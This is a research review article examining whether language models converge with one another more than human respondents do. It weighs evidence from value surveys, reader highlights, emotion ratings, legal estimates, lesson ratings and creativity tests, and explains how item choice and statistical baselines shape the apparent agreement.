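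The profiles are weak evidence of how often two models agree on individual dilemmas, which is what a person would want to know after asking two chatbots about a quarrel with a former partner. Suppose two models each choose among four options with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, independently of each other. They would pick the same option only 30 percent of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). Over 15,000 questions, however, their shares for each value would be almost identical, and their profiles would correlate at nearly 1. The true rate of agreement between models is probably far higher than 30 percent, but the correlation of 0.99 does not show that.

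For people, the only comparable figure is how often they repeated their own answers. Participants each saw five dilemmas twice, with the options in a different order, and chose the same action 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Even a perfect copy of a participant would not match that person much more often than that.

All the participants were American, so the study has no Chinese human average to compare with its finding that Chinese and American models behave alike. The similarity would reflect a wider human consensus if Chinese participants had produced the same average. If they had not, Chinese developers would have built models with American priorities, which would be a more interesting convergence.

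### Do models give the majority answer?

Nguyen and colleagues tested agreement one claim at a time. They reused the 4,407 common-sense claims that 2,046 people had rated for Whiting and Watts. They asked 35 models, from Flan-T5-Small to GPT-5, the same questions those people had answered about each claim, which were whether they agreed with it and whether most people would. For each question, the researchers estimated how likely the model was to answer "yes" and counted the more likely answer as the model's.

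They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority, then combined the two scores as Whiting and Watts had done for claims. A model that always gave the majority answer to both questions would score 100 percent. Mixtral-8x22B scored highest, at 82.3 percent, and the average was 71.9 percent. GPT-5 scored 75.7 percent and Claude 3 Opus 75.4 percent.

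The median person scored 79.4 percent. For each person, the researchers rescored every model on the 50 claims that person had rated. Twenty-five of the 35 models fell below the median person, and even Mixtral-8x22B outscored only 64.5 percent of people.

The models therefore do not simply repeat what most people think, at least about these claims, which include many opinions and sayings as well as facts. GPT-4o's explanations suggest one reason. It answered "no" to the claim that people open a window when they feel hot, and when the researchers had it continue, it wrote that some people use fans or air conditioning instead. Readers will accept the claim if they take it as a rough generalisation but not if they read it strictly.

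The comparison slightly favours people, because each person's own rating helped to decide the majority. If a claim divides the population evenly and has 23 raters, each rater agrees with the majority 58 percent of the time, while someone whose rating was not counted would agree half the time. The advantage disappears on claims that nearly everyone accepts. When the researchers also counted each model's answer towards the majority, scores rose by one to two points and the ranking of the models barely changed, so the advantage probably explains only a small part of the result.

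Nguyen and colleagues' main results compare models with people and do not include a rate of agreement between models, but the scores limit what that rate can be. If two models match the majority on shares $c_1$ and $c_2$ of yes/no claims, they agree with each other on a share between $c_1 + c_2 - 1$ and $1 - |c_1 - c_2|$. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 71.9 percent of claims and Claude 3 Opus on 73.4 percent, so the two models gave the same answer on at least 45 percent and at most 98.5 percent. If they departed from the majority independently, they would agree on about 60 percent.

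By the same reasoning, two people who each match the majority 79 percent of the time would agree on about 67 percent of claims, or somewhat more because some claims are much less divisive than others. Two models could agree far more or far less often than this, so we can't determine from the scores whether models agree with one another more than people do. But given these scores, any two models that agree nearly all the time must also depart from the human majority on many of the same claims.

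A second test gives indirect evidence. The researchers treated each model as a simulated population, so a 70 percent probability of "yes" meant that 70 percent of the population agreed. They scored every claim for how widely the simulated population accepted it and how well its members predicted that acceptance, then correlated those scores with the human ones. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43 and GPT-4o reached 0.13, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample.

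The gap is larger than it appears from those numbers, because the models' scores were compared with the full human sample, which has twice as many raters per claim as either half. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full sample's scores have a reliability of about 0.75, so a perfect simulation should correlate with them at about 0.87.

Many models gave answers close to 0 or 100 percent, which lowers these correlations even where a model agrees with most people. A model that answers "yes" with near certainty to both questions gives a claim nearly the maximum score, whether 95 percent of people accept it or only 60 percent. A model can therefore have a low correlation because its answers lack gradation, as well as because its opinions are unusual.

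The best single model explained 17 percent of the variation in the human scores, and all 35 together explained 36 percent, so the models were not interchangeable. Some of the difference between them must come from the range of model sizes, because scores within a family tended to rise by about 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. A panel of only large, recent models might be more alike.

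### Where models fall among human value types

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) compares whole profiles again, but with far more people and models. The researchers converted the answers of about 95,000 respondents to the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey into scores on Schwartz's ten values, and grouped respondents with similar scores. Five types emerged:

| Type | Share of respondents | Main features |
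|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Subdued scores on all ten values |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, high power and self-direction |

They then put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the models on the same map. The large commercial models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range, mostly near the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest type. Smaller open models were more spread out. If this is right, leading models resemble one another in ways that are unusual among people, which is the opposite of what the match between averages in VALACT-15K suggests.

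The results differ partly because the studies used different instruments. Huang's group found that models gave little weight to stimulation on the Schwartz questionnaire, but in the value-types study, stimulation ranked first for GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Huang's group tested different versions of GPT and Claude, but it seems unlikely that both companies' models changed in the same way. The conversion from survey answers to Schwartz's values probably accounts for some of the difference, because the World Values Survey includes questions about religion, politics and trust as well as personal priorities. A claim that models share a particular set of values needs support from more than one instrument.

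The models also differed in type. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao 1.5 were closest to Conventional Authority. Gemini's three highest values were universalism, hedonism and benevolence, while GPT-4.1's were stimulation, hedonism and self-direction. The paper notes that models given identical prompts show "highly distinct subjective viewpoints", which is hard to reconcile with a single shared core unless the differences are small compared with those among people.

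The main evidence that models lie outside the human range is a distance between clouds of points. Each country forms a cloud of its respondents' profiles, and each model forms a cloud of its own varying answers. If a cloud has centre $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes its spread, the squared distance between two clouds is

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + D(\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2),$$

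where $D$ is a term that grows as the spreads become less alike. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even the nearest country, and about 92 percent of the squared gap came from the first term, the distance between the centres.

Country averages lie close together, however, because most of the variation in values is among people in the same country. If a tenth of the variance lies between countries, a typical person is about twice as far from their own country's average as two typical countries' averages are from each other, so many ordinary respondents would also fail the test that the models failed. Comparing each model's centre with individual people would show how unusual it is. The two-dimensional map, on which the models sit at the edge of the human cloud, is only a rough substitute because the method that produced it, UMAP,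 keeps similar profiles close together but does not preserve the distances between separate groups.

The study also reports that 11 of 21 representative models had a smaller spread than any country. This compares a model's variation from one query to the next with the variation among thousands of different people. It shows that each model is fairly consistent with itself, but not whether two models agree. Comparing the spread of the 106 centres with the spread of 106 randomly chosen people would be more relevant.

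### When models disagree with one another

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025) found much less convergence. They had six models and 100 American crowdworkers complete 30 tasks of the kind people give to an AI assistant, such as choosing a flight, suggesting recipes, dividing students into study groups or working out a restaurant bill with a tip. Each model did every task 100 times, at its default temperature if it had one. The models, tested in August and September 2024, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

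The models differed significantly from one another on 27 of the 30 tasks. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 tasks. Some of the differences were large. For example, GPT-3.5 often tipped less than 10 percent, while Gemini and the people averaged nearly 20 percent.

Two models can differ by a statistically significant amount and still agree on most answers. Suppose one model chooses the cheaper shop in all 100 runs and another does so in 94. If both had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would have a probability of about 3 percent under a standard exact test, so the difference would usually count as significant. Yet an answer from one model would match an answer from the other 94 percent of the time. Such tests are very sensitive to small gaps when models nearly always repeat their answers, because there is little random variation.

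The count of 27 also includes tasks on which even one of the six models differed from the rest, so the other five could still agree. On the study-group task, GPT-4o often spread high-achieving students across the groups, as people did, while the other five models separated students by apparent ability. Ten of the 15 possible pairs of models therefore took the same approach. On another task, about three quarters of the people paid 11 percent more to buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market, and most of the models rarely did. Two random people would make the same choice about 62 percent of the time, and two of the models that rarely paid more would do so more often.

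The human comparison group also has a different structure. The tests treat a model's 100 runs like answers from 100 people and check whether two sets of answers could come from the same source. If six people could each be asked 100 times without remembering their earlier answers, their answers would probably also differ significantly on most tasks. Someone who always tips 18 percent differs significantly from someone who always tips 20 percent, but few people would say that the two hold different values. The study shows that the models are not interchangeable, but it does not show that they are less alike than people.

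The choice of models also matters. The researchers deliberately included an older and a newer version from OpenAI and from Meta, and the versions often differed. The correlations in Mazeika's study suggest that models of mixed capability agree less than equally capable ones. Many of the tasks are also open-ended, and two lists of songs or recipes can differ in more ways than two choices between the same pair of shops. These explanations account for part of the 27, but probably not all. GPT-3.5's small tips could reflect poor arithmetic, but the split over study groups looks like a real difference in approach between GPT-4o and the other models.

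The other contrary case is *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, about their use of AI. Each of six models then answered ten times as each professional, using details such as role, sector and experience. Agreement among the models was "uniformly low" and no higher than their agreement with the professionals.

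The professionals also disagreed widely with each other, so the result does not show that models agree less than people. Six people give only 15 pairs, and these six came from several countries and from sectors as different as healthcare and energy. Many of the questions were about the respondent's own workplace, including how many alerts it received each day and what share of them were false alarms. Honest experts from different workplaces should answer these differently. A model given only a short description of the expert has to guess, and if two models guess differently, that does not mean they have different opinions.

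The models also gave only partly consistent answers when the same prompt was repeated, which limits how far they could agree with one another. Two of the six were small versions of Llama, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and small models tend to give less stable answers. Some questions allowed several options, which makes close matches rarer. For these questions, the study's main measure divides the number of options both respondents ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked. If two respondents each tick four of eight options and have two in common, they score two divided by six, or 0.33.

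The models agreed much more when the researchers asked for the answers of a whole group. Each model had to reproduce how 20 practitioners had split their answers in an earlier survey. The models' distributions were similar to one another and, in overall shape, to the human one, but most models were far from the actual proportions on a stricter measure that penalises errors on rare answers. The researchers repeated the test with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, except for 2020, and in every year the models' distributions were closer to one another than to the human results. Agreement among the same models can therefore depend on whether each plays an individual or describes a population.

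## Studies of ratings, estimates and free choices

In every study in the previous section, people answered at a researcher's request, and they may have agreed partly because they were all following the same instructions. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* avoids this problem by using passages that people had already chosen to highlight, for their own purposes, while reading web pages.

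### What readers highlight when nobody asks them

The researchers used 120 public web documents and 2,523 sets of highlights, each made by one reader in one document. Eighteen models from 11 developers received the same documents as numbered sentences and ranked every sentence by importance. The researchers kept the top fifth of each ranking, which is 14 sentences for the median document of 70.

Readers don't rank sentences, and some mark far more than others. When a reader had marked more than a fifth of a document, the researchers randomly sampled the marks down to a fifth. When a reader had marked less, the researchers excluded them for that document. Only 19 percent of the reader-document pairs qualified, so the human data come from people who highlight a lot.

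Two selections can overlap simply because both favour long sentences near the top of the page. The study therefore compares the actual overlap with the overlap between imitation selections. To build an imitation, the researchers swap each chosen sentence for one of similar length from a similar part of the document. If $A$ and $B$ are the two selections, $A'$ and $B'$ their imitations, and $b$ the number of sentences in each, then

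$$\text{excess}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B| - \mathbb{E}\,|A' \cap B'|}{b},$$

where $|A \cap B|$ is the number of sentences in both selections and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many imitations. The result should be zero for selections that have nothing in common beyond position and length. As a check, the researchers compared models with random selections, and every such pair came within 0.006 of zero.

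On the median document, two readers share 4.1 of their 14 sentences, and position and length predict that they would share 3.5. Their excess agreement is the difference divided by 14, or +0.040. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7 sentences where position and length predict 5.9, and their excess agreement is +0.203.

The baseline here uses position and length instead of the human answer split used earlier for survey items. A positive figure therefore doesn't show that two models agree more than people do, and it has to be compared with the readers' +0.040.

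| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | +0.040 |
| Two of the smallest models (median) | +0.041 |
| Two models (median of all 153 pairs) | +0.093 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice | +0.101 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | +0.203 |
| One reader, two random selections from the same marks | +0.239 |
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | +0.272 |

The median pair of models agrees 2.3 times as much as two readers do, and the smallest models agree no more than readers do. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agree more than about 93 percent of the other pairs do. They agree with each other 75 percent as much as GPT-5.4 agrees with its own second answer.

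Newer models also agreed more. Pairs of models from 2024 typically reached +0.056, and pairs from 2026 reached +0.178. But most of the 2026 models were also large and closed, so the study does not show whether recency, size or something else caused the difference.

Subtracting the overlap expected from position and length may remove some real agreement. Two random selections of a fifth of the sentences would overlap by 20 percent on average. Accounting for position and length raises the expected overlap to about 25 percent for readers and 42 percent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. These two models therefore share a much stronger preference for sentences of certain lengths and positions than readers do. If they favour such sentences because they judge them important, the measure understates how much they agree.

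### Whether the models pick what a crowd of readers would pick

Models might agree with one another because each approximates what readers in general find important, and the study provides some evidence on this. The sentences that six readers marked most often predicted another reader's marks with an excess agreement of +0.056, which the researchers treat as a ceiling for predicting one reader's marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 18 models, reached +0.047, and GPT-5.4 reached +0.032.

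The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agree with each other at 3.6 times this ceiling, which measures how well a crowd predicts one person. If each model resembles a crowd, the matching human comparison would be agreement between two crowds, which should be much higher than the ceiling. The researchers don't report this figure. Their results show that most pairs of models agree more than two individual readers do, but not that the models' shared choices go beyond a pooled human view.

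It is also unclear what the models' shared preference consists of. The sentences that only models chose were longer and came earlier than those that only readers chose. Once the researchers held length and position fixed, none of eleven surface features, such as definitions or the use of the first person, reliably separated the two sets of sentences.

### How solid the gap between models and readers is

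A model's selection contains its top choices, but a reader's selection is a random sample of the sentences the reader marked. The median reader marked about one and a half times as many sentences as needed, so the sampling discarded about a third of that reader's marks, perhaps including the most important ones. The random sampling lowers agreement between readers but not between models.

To measure the effect, the researchers applied the same procedure to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. For a reader with 21 marks, for instance, they took a model's top 21 sentences and drew 14 at random. The two models' excess agreement fell from +0.203 to +0.122, which was still about three times that of two readers. Their lead over the readers fell from 0.163 to 0.082.

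The fairest comparison may be with readers who marked only slightly more sentences than necessary, because the random draw discards little of what they marked. Among these, two readers reached +0.054 and the two models, treated the same way, reached +0.204, but this comparison covers only 37 documents. Among readers who marked at least two and a half times as many sentences as needed, both figures fell to about zero, so the measure no longer distinguishes agreement from chance.

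The study also assumes that readers chose independently. The platform can show readers other people's highlights, but this setting is off by default, and the researchers cannot check how many readers turned it on. Seeing these highlights would probably have made readers agree more, in which case the true gap is larger than reported. The same reader may also appear in several documents, which the researchers cannot check because the data contain no identities. This would make the reported margins of error too narrow.

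Both authors, Kazuki Nakayashiki and Keisuke Watanabe, work for Glasp, the company whose highlighting platform supplied the data. Glasp collects human highlights, so it has an interest in showing that they contain something models miss. The authors reduce this concern by writing down their predictions for the main panel before running it, reporting predictions that failed, and describing two earlier versions of their measure that gave wrong results. An independent group using highlights from another service could still find a different gap.

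### Do instructions make people agree more?

The highlight study argues that paid, instructed participants agree more than people do unprompted. This is plausible, but the study does not test it, because nobody gave the highlighters the models' prompt. Readers also highlight for different purposes, such as quoting a sentence or remembering a fact, and their low agreement could come from that rather than from the lack of instructions itself.

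The researchers tested how much a change of purpose affects a model's choices. When they asked the model to predict what a reader would mark, instead of ranking sentences by importance, the agreement between its new and original choices was 39 percent of its agreement with itself under the original prompt. When they only reworded the prompt, the figure was 91 percent. On the same scale, agreement between two readers was 16 percent of a reader's self-agreement. A difference in purpose therefore seems to explain part of the gap between models and readers, but not all of it. However, the 39 percent is hard to interpret because the model also agreed with readers slightly less under the new prompt, so it may have done the task worse.

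Earlier research suggests that instructions do not bring agreement among people close to the level of models. The highlight study cites an experiment by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), who gave crowdworkers, trained annotators and ChatGPT the same rules for labelling texts. ChatGPT was more consistent on average than either human group, but the experiment compared agreement between two answers from one model with agreement between two different people. The highlight study also cites work from 1961 in which people chose different sentences from one another to make up an abstract, and the same people chose differently later.

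A direct test would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same documents. One group would receive the models' prompt, and the other would read without instructions and mark whatever they liked. If people in the first group agreed with one another more, the difference would show how much instructions raise the human baseline.

### Emotion ratings and random groups of people

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compares eight models with random groups of people. The study uses 270 short scenarios, each written to fit one of 15 emotions, such as guilt, pride or boredom. Participants imagined being in the scenario and feeling the named emotion. They then answered 17 questions, including how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it took and who was responsible, on a scale from 1 to 11. The researchers recruited 72 Americans online, and each rated 30 scenarios. After poor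 responses were removed, each scenario had about 3.7 ratings per question on average.

The models answered the same questions for every scenario. Each model's ratings for one emotion form a cloud with one point per scenario, and the researchers measured the distance between two models' clouds. No person had rated all the scenarios for an emotion, so the researchers randomly divided the participants into eight groups, averaged the ratings within each group, and measured the distances between the groups' clouds in the same way. They repeated the division 300 times.

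The average distance was 2.37 between two models and 4.14 between two human groups. The models were closer to one another than the human groups were on all 15 emotions. Models from the same developer were not significantly more alike than models from different developers, and the researchers suggest that shared pretraining data may be the reason.

Comparing models with large groups of people, rather than with individuals, can show whether the models agree more than a pooled human view would explain. The groups in this study were too small for that. Each had about five people, who together rated on average only 6.6 of an emotion's 17.4 scenarios. Each scenario had 3.7 ratings spread over eight groups, so a group that covered a scenario had on average only about 1.2 ratings of it. Most group averages were therefore one person's rating, and the distance between groups is mainly a distance between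 individuals who happened to rate different scenarios.

Noise explains much of the gap. When the researchers added random error to the models' ratings to match the error in the human ones, the distance between models rose from 2.37 to 3.76. This left a gap of 0.38 to the human groups, about a fifth of the original. The researchers say they added the same error as in their other analyses, where it matches the error in an average of all 3.7 ratings per scenario. If so, they added too little, because the human groups had only about 1.2 ratings per scenario.

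Small clouds also tend to be further apart than large ones, even if they come from the same source. When the researchers cut the models' clouds to the size of the human ones, without adding noise, the distance between models rose by 0.39, about as much as the gap that remained after they added noise. They report no result with both corrections, so it is uncertain whether any gap would remain.

A second measure averages ratings over all the scenarios for an emotion, so each average for a group combines about eight ratings. The researchers ranked the 17 questions by average score for each emotion and computed Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.895 among the models and 0.617 among the human groups. The human groups' concordance was 0.378 for disgust and 0.837 for happiness, while the models' was above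 0.8 for every emotion.

These coefficients correspond to average rank correlations of 0.88 between two models and 0.56 between two groups of about five people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the human groups would need almost 30 people each, nearly six times as many, to agree as closely as the models. When the researchers split all the participants into two random halves, the average profiles for a given emotion correlated at 0.911. The two statistics are not identical, but fairly small crowds seem to agree about as closely as the models do.

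The study's other main finding was that models placed the emotions further apart than people did and varied less between scenarios for the same emotion. This is harder to explain in the same way. The researchers recalculated the human figures with more and more raters per scenario and extrapolated to an unlimited number. The ratio of the distance between emotions to the variation within one was 1.29 with the available raters and an estimated 1.39 with unlimited raters, while the models' ratios ranged from 1.90 to 2.53. Averaging over people therefore doesn't seem to produce categories as sharp as the models'.

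### Estimates of what the law would call reasonable

People are expected to disagree when they estimate what is legally "reasonable", a standard that courts apply without a fixed number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people to estimate quantities in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how long a police traffic stop should take. About half the people estimated the reasonable quantity, as the models did, and the other half estimated the ideal quantity, so only about 250 people can be compared directly with the models. Each person answered once, while each model answered every question 20 times.

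The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions. The models' answers were usually more tightly bunched, but not always. The table shows the median distance of an answer from the group's median answer for some of the questions:

| Quantity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected extra costs on a $10,000 building contract | $500 | $0 |
| Price of a permit for a demonstration in a park | $75 | $0 |
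| Length of a traffic stop | 3 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Likelihood that a polluting company will pollute again | 25 points | 10 points |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 8 days | 60 days |
| Acceptable error in a used car's mileage | 100 miles | 2,000 miles |

A median distance of zero means that at least half of the answers were identical, so two answers drawn at random would match at least a quarter of the time. The study lists the median distance for 22 questions. Models varied less than people on 13 of them, as much on four, and more on five.

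On the question about detention, the models disagreed with one another far more than people did, but nearly all of them gave a longer period than the typical person. The models' median was 90 days and the people's was 10, and a randomly chosen model answer was longer than a randomly chosen person's 94 percent of the time. Patel and colleagues also found that models allowed more time before a criminal trial and longer restrictions on employees who leave for a competitor. They suggest that models may favour governments and companies.

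Another explanation is that the models recalled legal rules. Nearly all of them said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, and California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order. The answers to these two questions probably appear in the training data, although Patel and colleagues think that is unlikely for such questions. In such cases the models' agreement resembles agreement on a test question, and a panel of lawyers might also give similar answers.

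The test of spread treats the models' 520 answers as independent, but they came from only 26 models, including six versions of Claude, and repeated answers from one model tend to be alike. The test therefore overstates the certainty of the difference. Still, if half of all the answers are identical, many models must have given the same number.

### Ratings of lessons by models and trained experts

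In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) compared 16 models with experts. They gave the models transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons in the United States and asked them to rate seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher responded to pupils' mistakes. Trained raters had already scored the same lessons with established rubrics for an earlier research project.

The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the experts' ratings. Each model's scores for different aspects of teaching also tended to rise and fall together more than the experts' scores did. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models rate every aspect using a shared general impression of good teaching, while experts learn to tell the aspects apart.

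This comparison is between two models' agreement with each other and a model's agreement with an expert. It does not show that models agree with each other more than experts do, because two experts could also agree more with each other than with a model. Alternatively, experts' ratings might be so noisy that even a perfect model could not correlate closely with them. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that experts using these rubrics disagree considerably.

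The experts also watched videos, while the models read transcripts. A teacher's tone of voice could therefore affect every expert's rating without affecting any of the models' ratings. This would lower agreement between models and experts, but not agreement among models.

Unlike the other studies, this one also compares the ratings with how much the pupils learned. For each teacher, the earlier project had estimated how much pupils' test scores rose over a year, relative to the rise expected from their earlier results and circumstances. The models' ratings were only weakly related to these gains, and often negatively. When Hardy and Kim considered only cases where three models gave the same rating, the relationship frequently became worse. A school therefore has little reason to trust a rating more because three models agree on it. However, the estimates of learning are noisy, and they describe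 a teacher's whole year, not the lesson in the transcript.

### Open-ended answers

Agreement is harder to measure when respondents write their own answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used three standard creativity tests, which produce short answers in a fixed form. One asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each following from the one before. The third asks for ten words as unrelated as possible.

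The researchers tested 22 models and 102 people recruited online. Because related models may produce similar answers, the researchers used only seven models, each from a different developer, in their statistical comparisons. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists, and measured the distances between the lists.

Individual models did at least as well as people on originality. But the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were, even after Wenger and Kenett controlled for differences in how the two groups laid out their answers. Instructions that encouraged creativity made the models' answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

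The argument that instructions make people more alike may not apply here, since these tests ask people to be original. That could make their answers less alike than if they wrote down the first use of a fork that came to mind, which would lower the human baseline for agreement and make models look more unusual.

Online participants may also use chatbots to write their answers, which would make the human group look more like the models. Wenger and Kenett checked response times and included attention tests to catch this. As a second comparison, they used earlier data from people who had taken the tests in person, around 2022 or before. Those data are public, so models may have trained on them, which would make the models look more like the human group.

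*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and co-authors, examines a much wider range of open-ended prompts. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, individual models repeated themselves and different models gave strikingly similar answers. Unlike Wenger and Kenett's results, neither finding shows that models agree more than people do, because both compare models only with models.

### What paid participants, experts and unprompted readers can show

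The studies differ in whom they chose for the human side and in what they compared with agreement among models:

| Study | People | Agreement among models compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reader highlights | Readers with no task | Agreement between two readers |
| Emotion ratings | Paid participants | Agreement between groups of about five |
| Legal estimates | Paid participants | Spread of individual answers |
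| Lesson ratings | Trained experts | Agreement between models and experts |
| Creativity tests | Paid participants | Similarity between two people's answers |

Paid participants can answer the same question as the models, in the same words, which makes them suitable for claims about second opinions. Somebody who asks a chatbot which parts of an article matter could ask a friend the same question. For this purpose, agreement among people who were given a question is therefore not an inflated baseline, even if people agree less when nobody asks them anything.

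Unprompted readers are a better comparison for claims about what happens when software makes a choice that people used to make for themselves. If a program highlights an article for everyone, its highlights replace the ones readers would have made based on their own interests. The highlight study suggests that readers' highlights would vary much more than those of two leading models. It cannot show how much of this variation comes from different opinions about what matters rather than different purposes.

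Experts are the right comparison when a model would do a trained person's work, such as rating lessons or giving legal advice. However, their agreement comes partly from training. The raters of the mathematics lessons had to pass a certification and then took part in regular sessions to keep their scoring consistent. High agreement among such raters would show that the training worked, but would be a poor guide to how much people in general agree.

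Unprompted evidence about values is scarce. People highlight articles every day, but few rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10 unless a researcher asks. Behavior such as giving to charity is ambiguous evidence of values, because two people can make the same donation for different reasons. Questionnaires therefore remain the main source of human baselines for values.

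## How the choice of questions changes apparent convergence

The human baseline depends on which items a questionnaire includes. Suppose models from different developers agree 95 percent of the time on every item. On items that split people 95/5, two random people agree 90.5 percent of the time, so agreement among the models is only 4.5 points above the human baseline. On items that split people 55/45, two random people agree 50.5 percent of the time, and the difference is 44.5 points.

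The overall excess agreement for a questionnaire therefore depends on its mix of items. If a fifth of the items split 55/45 and the rest split 95/5, the models' excess agreement is 12.5 points. If the proportions are reversed, it is 36.5 points. Two research groups could publish these figures about the same models and population and seem to contradict each other. Kappa would not reconcile the figures, since its calculation does not use the human splits.

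Real models probably do not agree equally often on every item. The last two columns of the table instead describe models that have each learned the human split and answer at a temperature of one third, which means cubing the probability of each answer and rescaling.

| Human split | Two people agree | Lead of models that agree 95% everywhere | Agreement of models at temperature 1/3 | Their lead |
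|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 50.5% | 44.5 points | 54% | 4 points |
| 70/30 | 58% | 37 points | 86% | 28 points |
| 80/20 | 68% | 27 points | 97% | 29 points |
| 95/5 | 90.5% | 4.5 points | 100% | 9.5 points |

On the most divisive items, these models agree with each other barely more than people do, because those items have no clear majority answer for the models to exaggerate. The gap between model and human agreement is largest when about three quarters of people agree. A questionnaire of only near-even items would make the models look almost as varied as the public. Adding contested items therefore does not always widen the gap, and the only way to find the effect is to measure the gap at each level of human agreement.

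### How polls, tests and value inventories choose items

Pollsters mostly ask about matters in dispute, since they learn little from a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. Psychologists who build tests usually try out a long list of questions on a trial group and drop the ones that everybody answers alike, because those questions cannot distinguish one person from another.

For a yes/no item, the connection with agreement is exact. If a share $p$ of people say "yes", the variance of the answers is $p(1-p)$, and pairwise agreement is

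$$A = 1 - 2p(1-p).$$

Choosing items for their variance is the same as choosing them for disagreement. If half the items on a candidate list split people 95/5 and the other half split them 60/40, two randomly chosen people will agree on about 71 percent of the items on average. If the test's builder drops the 95/5 items, that figure falls to 52 percent. A researcher who gives the finished test to models will probably find a larger gap between models and people than the original list would have shown.

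Value inventories, by contrast, make convergence look stronger, because they list goals that most people approve of to some degree. Even after each respondent's ratings are centred on their own mean, the broadly shared order of priorities remains.

Apparent agreement depends as much on the form of a question as on its topic. If researchers ask whether loyalty to friends is important, perhaps 95 percent of people will say that it is. If they ask the same people, with the same values, to choose between loyalty to friends and personal freedom, the answers might split 55/45. Datasets of dilemmas, including VALACT-15K, ask for choices, so one would expect them to show less agreement among people than a list of ratings does.

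### What a shared answer is evidence of

People often cite agreement among models as evidence that something links them, such as overlapping training data. The strength of that evidence depends on what unlinked models would have answered.

Suppose that an unlinked model answers each item as a randomly chosen person would, while linked models always give the same answer. Two unlinked models agree on a 95/5 item with probability 0.905, so each agreement favours a link by a factor of 1/0.905. If the items are independent, ten agreements favour it by

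$$\left(\frac{1}{0.905}\right)^{10} \approx 2.7,$$

which is weak evidence. Ten agreements on 55/45 items favour a link by $(1/0.505)^{10}$, or about 930 to 1. Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios.

The 930 depends heavily on the answers to the ten items being independent. If all ten items concern immigration, and a person's answer to one determines their answers to the other nine, then ten agreements are no more evidence than one, and the ratio is about 2 to 1. Real questionnaires fall between these two cases, because they usually contain several items on each topic.

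Unlinked models may also tend to give the majority answer, which fits the evidence on single fixed questions better than the random-person assumption does. If they always did, they would agree on every item, as linked models would. Ten agreements with the majority would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 whether the items split 95/5 or 55/45, so they would not be evidence for or against a link.

Shared departures from the majority answer would still be evidence of a link between models. Suppose every model departs from the majority on 5 percent of items, with unlinked models departing independently and linked models departing on the same items. On any one item, two unlinked models both depart with probability 0.0025, and two linked models with probability 0.05. A shared departure therefore favours a link by 20 to 1, while a shared majority answer favours it by only 0.95/0.9025, or about 1.05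 to 1.

Consensus items were nearly useless under the random-person assumption, but they are the best ones for this test because the majority view is clear. On an evenly divided question, by contrast, a survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it may misidentify the majority if the true split is 51/49.

A shared departure may come from how models read the statements rather than from shared values. Any model that reads statements strictly, as GPT-4o apparently did with the claim about opening a window, would reject the same loose generalisations, even if it had nothing else in common with GPT-4o. Researchers should therefore read the items concerned before drawing conclusions about values.

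Models and people can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected verdicts and supporting reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions derived from the ETHICS benchmark. The models' verdicts often matched the human majority, but even then the models weighed considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert differently from people. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. But if they are, a model that agrees with people on these 500 questions could disagree with them on others where those considerations conflict.

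### Choosing scenarios because models disagree

Some researchers instead keep the questions on which models differ. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find weaknesses in model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. They reasoned that models are more likely to respond differently where a specification contradicts itself or leaves a gap.

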